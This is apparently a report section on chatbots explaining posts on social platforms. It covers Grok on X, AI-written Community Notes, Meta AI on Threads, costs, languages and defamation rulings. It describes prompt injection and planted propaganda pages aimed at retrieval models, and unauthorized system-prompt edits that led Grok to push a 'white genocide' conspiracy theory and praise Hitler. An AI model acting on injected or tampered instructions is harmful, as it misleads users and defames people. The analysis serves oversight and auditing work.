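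Outsiders can influence what the feature says because a model with retrieval reads whatever its search returns. They can publish false claims that the model may repeat, or hide instructions in the text, which is called prompt injection. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok made false accusations against Musk in August 2026 and then attributed them to prompt injection.

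### The prompt incidents of 2025

In February 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt briefly blocked answers saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said a former OpenAI employee had made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Grok was soon naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation again (TheWrap, *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader*).

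The next incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, even when people asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's statistics.

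xAI reversed the change and acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team working around the clock and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that on 15 May Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI didn't explain whether the same change had caused this.

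People noticed the May change quickly because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to posts about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for ordinary mistakes.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code behind the X bot restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

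xAI's staff tested the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

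xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt shortly before, over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI's explanation focuses on the later code update, so it isn't clear how much this instruction contributed.

Stricter reviews might stop an employee from changing a prompt without permission, as one did in May. The July fault came through a software update, so preventing it would also have required testing the bot on real threads before release. xAI could have included threads with extremist posts, since the restored instructions told Grok to match the tone of posts.

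Musk later concluded that the prompt wasn't enough to control Grok. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a 12 July post in which he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt. He blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and expected the next one to be much better. Retraining may well be the right way to remove antisemitism from a model, but it also lets an owner change political answers without leaving instructions that outsiders can read.

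### When Grok contradicts its owner

Despite these incidents, Grok often contradicts Musk. In an informal test in February 2025, the journalist Isaac Saul asked it to assess Musk's last 1,000 posts. Grok classified 48% as true, 22% as false and 30% as misleading or ill-informed, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Finds Over Half of His Tweets*. The percentages may not be reliable, because a chatbot can produce such figures without checking every post, but the answer was still unflattering to Musk.

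A study covered by PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* compared Grok's verdicts with those of other leading models. All the models agreed on every statement except one about how quickly life is likely to arise on Earth-like planets, a question scientists haven't settled.

Grok rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, and Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had done the same in earlier research. If xAI was trying to make Grok favour Republicans, the effect wasn't strong enough to reverse this pattern.

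This is good evidence against a large, constant bias in the owner's favour, but it can't rule out a brief or narrow one. Renault and colleagues' data covered eight months, and the July fault lasted 16 hours, about 0.3% of that time. Even if every answer during those hours had been wrong, the average would barely have changed.

### X's own note writers

Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to users. In May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of displayed notes, and Indicator described the people in control as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of these notes. He added that the program's most active users appreciated them.

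In October, DiResta, Silverman and Mantzarlis reported that X itself ran the six dominant accounts, all of which used the Community Writer. In September, the accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all displayed notes. Outsiders learned that X ran them from a paper by X's engineers and from the program's published code, which lists its accounts.

Human note writing was already concentrated. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of displayed notes, according to Indicator. But 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote notes in a typical month that year, so 1% of them would be at least 300 people. They didn't share an employer, whereas one company can change all six accounts at once.

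Raters still decide which of X's notes appear. Columbia Journalism Review found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, including one by a bot that seemed to lack the information that Trump was serving a second term. In its examples, raters kept the notes off the posts.

However, the Community Writer does most of the selecting before raters see anything. In June, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were displayed. Its filters discarded roughly five drafts in six. The filters are meant to predict what raters will find helpful, but changing them could also make notes on a particular subject rarer. Human contributors could still write notes on the posts it skipped, if they noticed them.

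*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* stresses that the Community Writer has the same access and quotas as any outside AI writer. X supplies these writers with lists of posts that users have questioned, and accounts with better records get longer lists:

| List | Posts per day | Median age of a post on the list | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | Any AI writer |
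| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | Writers with at least 100 notes and good enough ratings |
| XL | 6,489 | 529 minutes | The same writers |
| XXL | 24,389 | 185 minutes | Writers that also had at least 100 more displayed than rejected notes in the past 90 days |

These rules give reliable writers more to do, but they make it hard for a newcomer to catch up. A new bot typically finds out about a post hours after an established one. By then, the Community Writer may already have a note on it, and early notes tend to collect more ratings.

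Even under equal rules, X's engineers have a cost advantage, since they don't have to pay for Grok or for access to posts. X acknowledges in its paper that its comparison of AI writers doesn't account for differences in cost. DiResta and her co-authors found that about 9% of the Community Writer's notes earn "Helpful" status when deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific people. X's dominance therefore seems to come more from volume and speed than from better notes.

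Coleman's argument has some support, since raters also preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes to human ones. But the number of AI notes shown depends on how many X writes, as well as on how much people value them. X could keep the benefit and reduce its own control by giving outside developers free access to the same models and posts.

### Planting pages for a model to find

A propaganda campaign can publish the same false story on many websites, so that a search seems to return several independent sources. The pages may also end up in a model's training data. Canetta, the fact-checking coordinator, told DW that Russian propaganda had polluted language models in this way.

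The risk is probably greatest when a story is so new or obscure that few reliable pages cover it. Publishers and governments can make this worse by blocking bots, as DiResta found with many election websites. A propaganda site has an incentive to let bots in, so a model may find the false story and miss the official reply.

Chatbots mostly resisted foreign propaganda in the NPR and NewsGuard test, but it used known narratives, which fact-checkers are more likely to have covered.

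Propaganda can also reach Community Notes. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* examined 2,018 posts promoting material from Pravda, a network of websites linked to a Russian state influence operation. Of these posts, 156 had notes, and about 19 of the notes (12%) supported the propaganda. The sample is small, and ActiveFence is a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. The figure also doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat material from the network.

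A platform could restrict its feature to a list of trusted sites. This would keep out most planted pages but also exclude many local or specialist sources, and whoever chose the sites would gain a lot of influence over the answers.

### Coordinated rating

Because a note needs support from both sides, an organised group can hide an accurate note more easily than it can get a false one displayed.

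Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a group that seems to have used this weakness during the 2024 British election. Five accounts worked to protect 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They wrote notes saying that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the notes correcting the posts. An unusually high share of the corrective notes lost their "Helpful" status.

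Indicator doesn't know who ran the accounts, and acknowledges that some of their objections were right and some of their efforts failed. It also cites a simulation by researchers at Indiana University in which bad raters could suppress accurate notes when they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. If the same share applied to the people rating a single note, about three to ten bad raters could suppress a note with 50 ratings. The simulation used artificial data, so real raters might be harder or easier to overcome.

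Other claims of manipulation have less evidence. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), from the conservative American site The Federalist, accuses volunteers for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of organising to block notes. It relies on a user of the campaign's chat server and doesn't measure any effect on the notes.

A few people can also have a large influence without coordinating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). When they reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost that status. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, about 0.8% of the total, changed the status of many more.

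This shows how much the results depend on a few people, but not that those people are dishonest. Some notes would probably have fallen below the threshold even if the researchers had removed the same number of ratings at random. Very active raters may also give a good note approval from one side that it would otherwise lack.

The most active tenth of raters were more politically one-sided than the others and leaned Republican overall. The researchers measured this by counting approval of a note correcting a Republican's post as a sign of opposition to Republicans, and likewise for Democrats. This can make a fair rater look biased. Someone who approved 40 accurate corrections of Republican posts and 20 of Democratic ones would score −0.33 on a scale from −1 (fully Democratic) to +1 (fully Republican). But if Republican posts need more corrections, this flaw would make raters look more Democratic,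 so it wouldn't explain the most active raters' Republican lean.

X could limit how much one person's ratings count, as Nudo and colleagues suggest. This would reduce the influence of one very active rater, but five accounts that each rated a few dozen notes might stay under the limit. To catch them, X would have to look for accounts that repeatedly vote together on the same politician's posts.

### Published prompts and open data

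Published prompts let outsiders see some changes before they cause trouble. Anyone who checked xAI's GitHub page over the 4 July weekend could have read the new line about politically incorrect claims. But xAI later blamed the antisemitic posts on an instruction not to fear offending people, and Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this instruction didn't appear in the published history. He recommends publishing every new prompt automatically when it goes live.

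Even a complete record wouldn't show changes in training. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggests that the company may have adjusted the model itself. Different search results could also explain the change, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for more openness about these other controls.

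X publishes Community Notes and their ratings, which allowed Indicator to find the five British accounts and follow the growth of AI notes. The data can show that accounts act alike, but not who runs them, because contributors use pseudonyms. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traced the most active account to Web3 Antivirus, a company that automatically writes notes about cryptocurrency scams. X could require operators of automated accounts to identify themselves, and it could label its own accounts.

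X also releases data on the status of notes after a 48-hour delay, so outsiders may not detect a campaign until most of the post's audience has seen it. Grok's public replies are visible immediately, but X can remove them. The Decoder reports that X appeared to delete Grok's "white genocide" replies after the May incident, which would leave later researchers with an incomplete record.

### Competing models and outside audits

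A second model can expose a fault that affects only the first. In May 2025, anyone who asked Perplexity the same baseball question would have seen that something was wrong with Grok. Comparing models helps less when they make the same error, as when Grok and Perplexity both called the false story about Chinese cargo planes true. And when they give conflicting answers about a real post, as they often do, the user still has to find out which one is right.

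Outside audits can find shared errors because they compare the answers with known facts. ISD's test of models on election questions, for example, found large differences in accuracy between them. But an audit's results apply only to the questions and days it covers. A check made once a day at a random time would have about a two-thirds chance of falling within a 16-hour fault and a one-in-six chance for a four-hour fault. Hourly checks would fall within both.

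Auditors also have to test the public bot in real conversations. The May change altered the X bot's prompt, so a test through the API could have missed it. The July fault made Grok copy the tone of earlier posts, so it might have answered standard test questions normally and still praised Hitler in a hostile thread.

Full Fact notes that no independent, public-interest body systematically evaluates these AI services. X could make evaluation easier by keeping a public record of every Grok reply, including deleted ones, with the model version and prompt that produced it.

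## Speed, cost and languages

Each answer that uses a web search costs the platform between 3 and 20 cents at the prices AI companies listed in autumn 2026. Explaining posts only when users ask is therefore cheap, but explaining every post on a large network would cost millions of dollars a day.

### What one explanation costs

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the average English token at about three quarters of a word. The platform pays for the tokens the model reads (its instructions, the post, the comments and any web pages) and, at a rate three to eight times higher, for those it writes. Reasoning that users never see counts as writing. Each search usually adds a fee:

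cost = tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price + searches × search fee

Suppose the model searches twice and reads four web pages of 2,500 tokens each, Anthropic's figure for an average page. It also reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, post and comments, and writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The table applies these assumptions to a cheap model from Google, Grok at the prices in *Key Information* from SpaceXSI (the latest name of Grok's maker), and one of Anthropic's strongest models.

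| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 12,000 tokens | 0.4¢ | 2.4¢ | 12¢ |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.2¢ | 0.6¢ | 5¢ |
| Two searches | 2.8¢ | 1.0¢ | 2¢ |
| Total | 3.4¢ | 4.0¢ | 19¢ |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same token prices as Fable 5.1, and OpenAI charges the same search fee, so an answer from that model would also cost 19 cents.

With the cheap model, more than 80% of the cost is search. Google charges for every query the model sends, so splitting one question into five queries would cost 7 cents in search fees alone. With the strong model, most of the cost comes from reading, and four more web pages would add 10 cents. Explaining a joke or an abbreviation needs no search. An explanation that required the model to read 2,000 tokens and write 300 would cost about a seventh of a cent with the cheap model and 3.5 cents with the strong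 one.

For developers outside X, fetching a conversation can cost more than the rest of the answer. SpaceXSI charges half a cent for each post its search tool fetches, including parent and quoted posts, so a thread of 20 posts adds 10 cents to a 4-cent answer. DiResta objected to paying this kind of fee for her election bot.

Pictures and video also count as tokens. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for live conversation, Google charges the equivalent of 0.2 cents for a minute of video and 0.5 cents for a minute of sound. At that video price, a minute of video is about 2,000 tokens, less than an average web page. A model that processes video in so little detail could easily miss a shop sign that appears for a second, and processing it in more detail would cost more.

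### Answering questions or explaining every post

The feature's total cost depends mostly on how many posts it covers. Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English fact-checking requests between February and September 2025, or about 6,400 a day. Grok also answers many other questions, and X users mentioned it about 1.27 million times a day in early 2026. For automatic explanations, the table uses 500 million posts a day, a round number chosen for illustration.

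| Explanations per day | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 (fact-checking requests) | $220 | $260 | $1,200 |
| 1.27 million (all mentions of Grok) | $43,000 | $51,000 | $241,000 |
| 500 million (every post) | $17 million | $20 million | $95 million |

The last row comes to between $6 billion and $35 billion a year. A large platform would pay less than these list prices, because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts and X runs Grok on its own company's computers. But even a 90% discount would leave an annual bill of at least $600 million.

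People cost far more per post. R Street assumes that a professional takes 20 minutes to two hours to write a note, at $55.11 an hour, or $18 to $110 per note. Rating the notes takes even more work. R Street allows 1.5 minutes per rating, so the 304 ratings behind each displayed AI note take 7.6 hours of volunteers' time, worth $114 at its assumed rate of $15 an hour. X displays about one AI note in six, and writing six with the strong model would cost only about a dollar. X doesn't pay its raters, but their time is scarcer than the money needed to write the notes.

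### Storing answers

The simplest way to save money is to answer once per post and show the same answer to everyone who asks. Wack and Warren's final sample contains 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts, so reusing answers would have avoided generating 20% of them. The real saving would be larger because they collected only a tenth of the requests, so a post that ten people asked about would typically appear in their data once.

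Reusing a stored answer saves the most money on viral posts. Grok replied 312 times about the fake airport video from June 2025. At 19 cents each, those replies would have cost $59, compared with 19 cents for a single stored answer.

But nearly a third of Grok's early replies called that video real. If X had stored one of those, everyone who asked would have got the wrong answer. A correct answer can also become outdated, for example when "not yet known" stays up after a reporter has traced the footage. The platform should replace a stored answer when a new note or fact-check appears, and repeat the search after a few hours if people are still asking. Generating four versions in a day would cost only 76 cents.

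A stored verdict also doesn't help someone who asks who is in the video. To answer such questions, the platform could keep the evidence and have the model write a new answer from it. SpaceXSI charges a quarter of the normal price for text that Grok 4.7 has recently processed, so a second answer from the same evidence would cost 1.2 cents instead of 4. Generating five answers to look for contradictions, as suggested earlier for breaking news, would cost about 9 cents instead of 20.

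### Screening posts with a cheap model

For automatic explanations, a cheap model could read every post without searching and pass only suspicious ones to a strong model. If Flash-Lite read 500 tokens per post and wrote ten, it could screen 500 million posts for about $90,000 a day. If it passed on 5% of them, checking those 25 million posts with Fable 5.1 would cost $4.75 million a day. The total would be about 5% of the cost of checking every post with Fable 5.1.

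Screening would also make the alarms more reliable. In the earlier made-up example, 2% of posts were false, and the checker caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones. If the screen sent 80% of the false posts to the strong model, 8 million of the 25 million posts it sent would be false. The strong model would then raise 7.2 million correct alarms and 850,000 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right, compared with 27% without a screen. The 89% figure is probably optimistic, because true posts that look suspicious are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

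However, the system would catch 72% of false posts instead of 90%. A model that doesn't search has to judge a post by how it looks, so it would tend to miss calm, plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong date for a poll, and not pass them to the strong model.

Covering only widely seen posts is cheaper still. Explaining one post in a thousand with the strong model would cost $95,000 a day, and explaining the 24,389 posts on the longest daily list that X gives its AI note writers would cost about $4,600. But the first readers of a rumour would see no explanation, and a rumour in a small town might never be seen widely enough to get one. A platform could partly fix this by setting lower view thresholds for smaller countries and languages.

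Anthropic and Google also halve their token prices for work that can wait, but Google keeps its search fee the same. The cost of an answer would therefore fall only from 3.4 to 3.1 cents with the cheap model, but from 19 to 10.5 cents with the strong one. SpaceXSI says most such jobs finish within 24 hours, which is too slow for new posts.

### How much speed matters

Faster answers cost more. SpaceXSI charges double to put a request ahead of others, and Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Claude Opus 5.5. More thorough research takes longer, since each search often depends on the results of the one before.

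Paying for faster public replies would achieve little. Grok typically replies within about a minute, but people usually ask it about a post hours after the post appears. Bobek and colleagues found that those questions still came about four hours before the typical first Community Note and 15 hours before the typical displayed one. An extra minute of searching would barely reduce that lead, and it might prevent a wrong answer.

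Someone watching the screen after tapping a button is less patient, so the feature could explain what the post means immediately, then add a verdict when the searches finish. For popular posts, a stored answer would appear right away.

### Limits on free use

Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reports that from 12 March, X let only Premium and Premium+ subscribers summon Grok in a conversation. Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* suggests that X may have wanted to save money or rein in the bot, though it made the change quietly. By October, according to Wack and Warren, the restriction applied only at times of high demand.

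A limit that applies only at busy times suggests that X is short of computing capacity then. Cost alone seems a weaker explanation, because answering the extra mentions of Grok on the first day of the war with Iran would have cost only about $21,000 at Grok 4.7's list price. But chips that are answering free users can't serve paying customers at the same time, and the limit also gives people a reason to subscribe.

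TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reports that in November, Musk blamed unsustainable costs for reduced usage limits on Grok Bot, a separate product that carries out tasks for users.

SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists paid plans from $8 to $200 a month and a free plan with limited daily access to Grok. Eight dollars would cover 200 explanations at 4 cents each, far more than most people ask for. A free user may be able to ask Grok a question privately, but other readers of the thread won't see the answer.

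The restriction is most likely to apply during major news events, when more people ask and false posts spread quickly. Stored answers would help here too, because once a subscriber had asked about a post, X could show the answer to everyone else at almost no extra cost.

### Languages other than English

Bobek and colleagues found that just over half of requests to Grok on X in spring 2025 were in languages other than English. English made up 48.9% of requests, followed by Spanish at 9.3%, Portuguese at 6.8%, Hindi at 6.3% and Arabic at 5.3%. Other languages made up the remaining 23.4%.

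Bobek and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Qazi and colleagues and one by Wang, Tsang and Zhou, as evidence that how well language models fact-check varies by language. They also note that Grok's training data is mainly English.

The best-known accuracy figures therefore cover less than half of the feature's use. Renault and colleagues studied only English requests, and the PolitiFact test used claims from American politics. If a feature were right 90% of the time in English and 70% in other languages, its overall accuracy with Grok's mix of languages would be about 80%, but a test in English would show 90%.

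Weaker evidence could cause errors even if the model reads a language well. A local rumour in Hindi may have no English coverage, and a search in English might return only general news about the same event. The feature could search in both languages, which would raise the cheap model's cost from 3.4 to 6.2 cents. Anthropic notes that a text's token count also depends on its language. If a language took twice as many tokens as English, a Grok 4.7 answer would cost 7 cents instead of 4.

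Retrieval can also carry good evidence across languages. Grok cited the Persian fact-checking site Factnameh in 17 languages during the war with Iran, so people who can't read Persian could benefit from its work. But Grok misread the Arabic text in the fake airport video.

Mistakes in languages other than English may also last longer, because Community Notes is mostly in English and X launched its AI-drafted Collaborative Notes for English posts only. A platform should test the feature separately in each language, using claims that its speakers ask about. Translated American claims would be a poor substitute because much of the evidence about them is in English. Until the feature passes in a language, it could translate and explain posts in that language without giving verdicts. Users already ask Grok for this kind of help, such as translating speech in videos.

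## Why platforms have been slow: law, politics and business

Other large platforms have been slower than X to let a chatbot judge posts in public, but not to offer AI answers in general. Meta AI answers private questions on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, and EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies* notes that Meta had already added AI-generated summaries to three of its apps. Meta has, however, held back the public-reply design that X adopted in March 2025. Google puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results, so it faces similar legal questions even though it isn't a social network.

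Meta says it is going slowly because it wants to refine its products and hear from users first. Outsiders suspect legal, political and commercial motives, but they mostly infer these from court cases and from how Meta has designed its features.

### Meta's path from fact-checkers to a chatbot

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes instead. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Donald Trump returned to office 13 days later, and critics suspected that Meta also wanted to please him.

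Meta (2025) described the new system when it asked its Oversight Board for advice. The company started from X's published bridging algorithm. Notes can have up to 500 characters and must include one link. At the time, only people in the United States could write or see notes, and only on posts created there.

Meta planned to refine the system in the US before expanding it, and asked the Board how to decide which countries to exclude. It suggested several possible reasons. Contributors might fear retribution where speech is restricted, and they might find few reliable sources where the press isn't free. The algorithm might also work differently where people divide more along ethnic than ideological lines. An AI explanation feature would avoid the first problem, because a chatbot can't face retribution, but it would have just as much trouble finding reliable sources.

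In May 2026, Meta began publicly testing the @meta.ai account on Threads. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* reports that Meta called the feature an "early beta" that would give posts more "context". Meta's example question was why people were talking about the World Cup that month, which is much less risky than asking whether a politician is lying. Engadget compared the feature to Grok and wondered whether users would manipulate it in the same way.

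The first complaints were about the Meta AI account itself, not its answers. Everyone on Threads could see it, including people outside the five test countries, and nobody could block it. According to Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*, "Users cannot block Meta AI" became the top trend on Threads that day, with more than a million posts. Meta had previously told Engadget that people could mute the account or mark its posts "not interested", and they could also hide its replies to their own posts.

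Letting authors hide replies protects honest authors from mistaken fact-checks, but it also lets someone who posts a falsehood hide the correction. X doesn't let authors hide Community Notes.

Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, had a similar experience with an AI assistant for building custom feeds. The assistant's account was already the second most blocked on the network, after Vice President JD Vance's, when it had posted only an introduction. Some users evidently object to any AI account in their feed, however accurate it is.

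Meta made private chats with Meta AI available to all Threads users on 27 July 2026. According to The Next Web, Meta said some people wanted context from the AI without sharing the conversation publicly. The public test was still running in a handful of countries, and Meta was considering feedback before expanding it, according to Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026).

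TikTok has also relied on people. In April 2025, it announced Footnotes, a system for American users to write and rate notes on videos. Footnotes also uses a bridging algorithm. Unlike Meta, TikTok presented the notes as an addition to its work with professional fact-checkers.

### When the platform becomes the author

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally shields a platform from liability for information that others provide, such as a user's false post about a person. It doesn't cover information that the platform created or helped to develop, and an AI answer is arguably the platform's own creation.

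Two rulings from 24 March 2026 suggest that courts may treat content a platform's AI generates differently from content its algorithms only spread. The same federal judge in California decided both cases, which concerned scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. In Bouck v. Meta, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage. In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and he ruled that Section 230 protected the company.

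Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one way to read the Bouck ruling. On this reading, Section 230 may not cover new text that a model writes but may still cover someone else's words that the model repeats exactly. The judge still dismissed the victims' case in June because federal securities law barred their claims.

Legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer also argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. If they are right, the legal risk of an explanation depends heavily on who wrote it. The table below applies this reasoning to the designs covered so far. Its conclusions are inferences, since none of these rulings concerned notes or chatbot replies on a social network.

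| What readers see | Who wrote it | Likely protection for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A note by a user | The user | Strong |
| A note by an outside developer's AI | The developer's system | Probably strong, if the platform didn't supply the model |
| A note by the platform's own AI | The platform's system | Weak, even if users approved it |
| A chatbot's reply | The platform's system | Weak |
| An exact quotation from a fact-check | The fact-checker | Stronger than for a summary |

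This gives a platform a legal reason to prefer user-written notes to a chatbot, whichever is more accurate.

### American lawsuits over AI answers

Losing Section 230 doesn't make a platform liable for every mistake. Someone who sues for defamation generally must show that a false and damaging statement about them reached another person. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person can usually win by proving negligence.

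PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American lawsuits over AI defamation by late 2025. These are the main ones:

| Case | Alleged false answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | False allegations about a radio host | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
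| Wolf River v. Google | The state attorney general had sued the company | Pending |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault, criminal convictions and more | Court let it proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | He was serving life for murder | Court let part of it proceed in September 2026 |

OpenAI won the Walters case on three separate grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The court found that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the answer wouldn't have taken it as fact, that Walters hadn't proved fault, and that he couldn't recover any damages.

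According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the document he was asking about. He also had a copy of the real document and soon realised that the answer was invented. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger's post usually has nothing to compare the answer with, so a platform can't count on the same defence.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, can point to cancelled contracts, a kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed the cancellations in late 2024, and PPC Land reports that former customers blamed Google search results. They had read that the company had settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued the company. If Wolf River can link the cancellations to Google's AI, it will have a much clearer financial loss than Walters had.

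Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued two companies. He sued Meta first, over its AI connecting him with the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 (Parvini, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). He and Meta settled in August 2025.

Starbuck's case against Google concerns 22 answers from August to October 2025. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss it (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately shown who received the answers, what damage they did or that Google acted with actual malice. It didn't claim that the answers were true. It also didn't raise Section 230, and for this motion it assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the ruling settles neither question.

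The ruling is a poor guide to whether Starbuck will win, because Delaware courts decide at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. The judge even accepted, for now, a chatbot-generated claim that the AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots often invent such details, so Starbuck will eventually need better evidence. He will also have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

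His best argument may be that he warned Google. He says he wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, similarly claims that he first complained in May 2025 and that falsehoods about him were still appearing in AI Overviews in late September 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). If courts accept this reasoning, a platform will take a greater legal risk by ignoring a complaint than by making the original mistake.

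Google has relied on disclaimers in both cases. In Keene's, it argued that because of the warnings, ordinary users wouldn't believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). That argument is awkward for any company that wants people to use its AI to check facts. Neither court has decided whether the argument works, because neither knew which warnings users had seen.

All five cases concern invented facts about a particular person or company. A reply that only corrects a statistic is much less likely to defame anyone. The legal risk may therefore be greater when users ask who is in a video than when they ask whether its caption is true. Calling a post false can still harm its author's reputation, particularly if the chatbot adds that the author lied.

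### Stricter rulings in Germany

In the most relevant European case, Grok told a user on X on 6 August 2025 that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. On 23 September, the Landgericht Hamburg (2025), a regional court, issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from repeating the statement. Each violation could cost the company up to €250,000.

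Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* summarises the court's reasoning. Because the statement was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but offered no evidence. The court held xAI responsible, even though an AI wrote the reply, because the company ran the account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there. Grok had also described its answers as based on facts, which the court thought would lead users to give them more weight.

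A Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google on 28 May 2026. Someone had searched for a publisher's name and the German word for a fraud scheme, and the AI Overview described the publisher as known for disreputable practices. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that some of the claims appeared in none of the pages the overview cited. The court reasoned that the publisher couldn't sue those websites for claims they had never published, so nobody would be responsible if Google wasn't.

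Google argued that users could check the links and knew that AI makes mistakes. The court rejected this argument because the overview read like a complete answer and many people would only skim it. Explanation features could face a similar legal risk, since their users often ask equally loaded questions, such as "is this guy a scammer?"

Google also invoked the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It protects companies that only store other people's content, provided they act once they know it is illegal. The court found that Google was doing more than storing content, because its own AI had generated it. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the court added that the act in any case allows national courts to order a company to stop an infringement. The EU's AI Act didn't help Google either, because it gives people another way to complain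 but doesn't replace their right to sue.

The EU doesn't have a single rule on who is liable for a false AI answer. The Digital Services Act limits liability across the EU, but the claims in Hamburg and Munich came from German law, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. The Munich ruling isn't final, and Google has said it will appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Germany's highest civil court may soon consider a related question, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a case about false statements by a medical practice's chatbot (CMS, 2026, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*).

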